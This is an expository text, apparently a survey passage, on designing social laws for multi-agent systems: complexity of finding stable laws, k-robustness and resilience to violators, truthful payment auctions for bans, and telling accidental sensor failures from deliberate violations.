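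Ågotnes and colleagues show that a law everybody follows can't harm an agent that cares only about guarantees covering everything that might happen, such as never running out of power. If the agent already has such a guarantee, further prohibitions can't take it away. A law can never help an agent that cares only about keeping certain possibilities open.

A computer can quickly check whether a law is a Nash implementation by comparing each agent's payoff when it complies to its payoff when it alone disobeys. Finding such a law is NP-complete even for two agents, and finding an individually rational law is NP-complete even for one. Ågotnes (2012), in *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems*, adds that deciding whether a Nash implementation can achieve the designer's own objective is also NP-complete.

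### How many violators a law can survive

Incentives don't help against a computer virus or a robot that never received the law, and it may be hard to detect violations or to punish an offender in another country. In *Robust Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008) therefore ask how much disobedience a law can tolerate. A law is *k-robust* if it achieves its objective whenever at least *k* agents comply, whichever agents they are, and fails whenever fewer do. Its *resilience* is the largest number of violators it can always tolerate, which is *n* − *k* when there are *n* agents.

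In their example, four people at a conference share one printer, two scanners and three PCs:

| Person | Needs at the same time |
|---|---|
| a | printer and PC |
| b | printer and scanner |
| c | scanner and PC |
| d | scanner |

The agents take turns. The law requires any agent that has everything it needs to release it all on its next turn. The goal is for every agent to get what it needs again and again.

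If *a* disobeys, *a* can keep the printer forever and *b* never gets it, and vice versa, so both must comply. Their compliance isn't enough, because *c* and *d* could each keep a scanner, leaving none for *b*. If either *c* or *d* also complies, at least one scanner keeps circulating. The law therefore still works if only *c* or only *d* disobeys, but not if *a* or *b* does. Its resilience is 0, and it isn't k-robust for any *k*, since whether three compliant people are enough depends on which three they are.

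If *a* goes home, compliance by any two of the remaining three people is enough, so the law is 2-robust and can tolerate one violator. If all four people are present but each needs only a PC, the law can tolerate two violators, because the third PC still circulates. The same law can therefore be fragile or robust depending on the number of spare resources, and buying a second printer may help more with noncompliance than rewriting the law.

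A number is often too crude a condition, so Ågotnes and colleagues also let a designer use a logical formula. For example, a designer could specify that a plant won't overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown also works.

Checking whether any *k* compliant agents are enough is co-NP-complete, so finding a counterexample is as hard as solving an NP-complete problem. One difficulty is that more obedience can make some objectives fail. If the designer wants something to remain possible, an additional obedient agent may remove the only way for it to happen. This can't occur with a safety goal, because additional obedience only removes behaviour. To show that a safety goal holds despite any three violators among 50 agents, a designer needs to check only the 19,600 groups of three.

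A law that tolerates violators cannot be minimal, because it must include prohibitions that would be unnecessary if everyone obeyed. Suppose a law restricts agent 1 but achieves its objective even if agent 1 ignores it. The designer could then drop all of agent 1's prohibitions, so the law wasn't minimal. Ågotnes and colleagues note that every agent restricted by a minimal law must therefore comply for the law to work. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz expected less restrictive laws to be easier to enforce, and agents may be less tempted to break them, but each violation is more dangerous.

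A designer may also know that certain agents are reliable, for example because they belong to the designer's own company. The designer then needs a law that works if those agents comply, whatever the rest do. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, finding such a law is harder than checking a given one.

### Paying agents to accept a law

A designer can also pay agents for the actions they give up, but only the agents know what each ban costs them, and they have a reason to exaggerate. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* solves this with an auction. Each agent reports its cost for each ban, and the designer chooses a law and pays the agents according to rules announced in advance.

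The payment for each ban is the highest cost the agent could have reported and still received that ban. Suppose a robot loses 10 per ban. Given the other agents' reports, it would receive three bans if it reported a cost between 10 and 14, one ban between 14 and 20, and none above 20. If it reports its true cost, it receives three bans and a payment of 14 + 14 + 20 = 48, which is 18 more than the 30 it loses. If it reports a cost of 16, it receives one ban and a payment of 20, so it gains only 10.

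The paper proves that honest reporting is an agent's best choice whatever the others report, and that agents can expect to at least cover their costs. The mechanism gives the designer the highest expected profit, meaning the value of the law minus the payments, of any mechanism in which honesty is an equilibrium and agents don't expect to lose. However, the designer sometimes rejects a worthwhile law. If every cost from zero up to some maximum is equally likely, the mechanism counts each ban at twice its reported cost, so it would reject a law worth 40 whose bans cost the agents 25.

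These proofs assume that each agent has a single private cost, which is the same for every ban it faces. A robot that could easily do without one route but could not work without another doesn't fit this model. The proofs also assume that the agents' costs are independent of one another and that the designer knows how likely the different costs are.

The law with the highest profit need not be a useful law in Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's sense. In the paper's example, two agents share a storage device, and an error occurs if both write to it at once. The example assumes that the designer knows the costs and pays exactly that much. The most profitable of the eight laws compared forbids each agent to write while the other has control. It is worth 90 and costs 25, for a profit of 65. But it lets the agent in control keep the device forever, so the other has no guarantee of ever getting it.

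A stricter law also requires the agent in control to write immediately. The other agent then has priority and can take control by applying for it. This law ensures that both agents can always get control eventually, but its profit is only 56, because the designer valued that ability at 12 for each agent. If the designer had valued it at 17 each, the stricter law would have been the best of the eight. In this approach, a designer who considers liveness essential has to give it a high enough value.

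The paper calls its method self-enforcing, but it gives a better explanation of why agents would agree to a law than of why they would keep it. It treats compliance as voluntary if agents can expect to at least cover their costs, and then deletes the prohibited actions from the model. In a real system, the robot that received 48 could keep the money, use the prohibited actions anyway and save the 30 that obeying would have cost it. The designer would still need to withhold payment from violators or block the actions with a run-time guard.

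### What a single violation does to safety and to liveness

A law can fail because of a single unlawful step or because an agent disobeys permanently. Ågotnes and colleagues count the disobedient agents and let each one break the law any number of times. They contrast this with a logic by French, McCabe-Dansted and Reynolds that considers runs with at most one unlawful step.

One unlawful step can violate a safety goal, and obedience afterwards can't undo it. On the four-square grid, the robots have already collided by the time the red robot returns to the clockwise rule. A designer therefore needs to know whether any single unlawful step can lead directly to an unacceptable configuration. If so, the system needs a safeguard besides the law, such as sensors that let the other robot stop in time.

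Damage to liveness depends more on how long the disobedience lasts. If *d* keeps a scanner for an extra hour, the others may have to wait, but they can still reach their goals once it is free. The loss can become permanent only if *d* keeps the scanner forever. However, even a short delay can break the guarantee when agents have deadlines, as in Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's definition, which requires an agent to reach its goal within a limited number of steps.

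A single violation can also have lasting effects if it takes the system into a state the designer never considered. Suppose a robot leaves a hammer in a distant corridor and obeys the law from then on. Nobody is holding the hammer, but the other robots' plans all depend on it being in the toolbox. The law needs a further rule that requires some robot to fetch it. A duty that arises from a violation is called a *contrary-to-duty obligation*. *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems* proposes a way to analyse robustness in systems with such duties. It treats the severity of a violation separately from its repair, because severity depends on which property the designer wants to preserve. For example, the misplaced hammer may stop all repair work without increasing the risk of collisions.

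### Broken sensors and deliberate violations

A driver who doesn't see a red light and a driver who ignores it may cause the same crash, but different measures would have prevented it in each case. Making a law stable, threatening punishment or paying for compliance can influence the driver who ignores the light, because that driver chooses whether to obey. These measures don't help the driver who doesn't see the light, but better sensors might, and so might a simpler law that requires less sensing.

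When violations are accidental, tolerating even a few can make a social law much more reliable. Suppose each of 50 robots has a 1 percent chance of a sensor failure that makes it break the law, and the failures are independent. The chance that all 50 obey is only about 61 percent. If the law can tolerate any two violators, the chance that it still works rises to almost 99 percent. But robots of the same model may all fail together, for example in thick smoke or after a faulty software update, and then tolerating two violators helps little.

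Deliberate violators can choose the worst moment and the most important resource. A law's resilience, the number of violators it can tolerate, already accounts for this because it must hold for every group of that size, whatever they do. But it doesn't predict how many violators there will be. If agents gain by breaking a law, one successful violator may encourage others, and their number can quickly exceed any fixed limit.

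Enforcement can do harm if it confuses inability to obey with deliberate disobedience. Punishing a robot with a broken sensor as a cheat imposes a loss without preventing the next failure. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates monitoring what agents do, assessing the type of disobedience, and choosing the response. A robot with a broken sensor could then go to a workshop, while a company that programmed its robot to keep the tools could face a penalty. Assessment is the difficult step because monitoring records only behaviour, and a company can try to avoid the penalty by programming its robot to act as if its sensor had failed.
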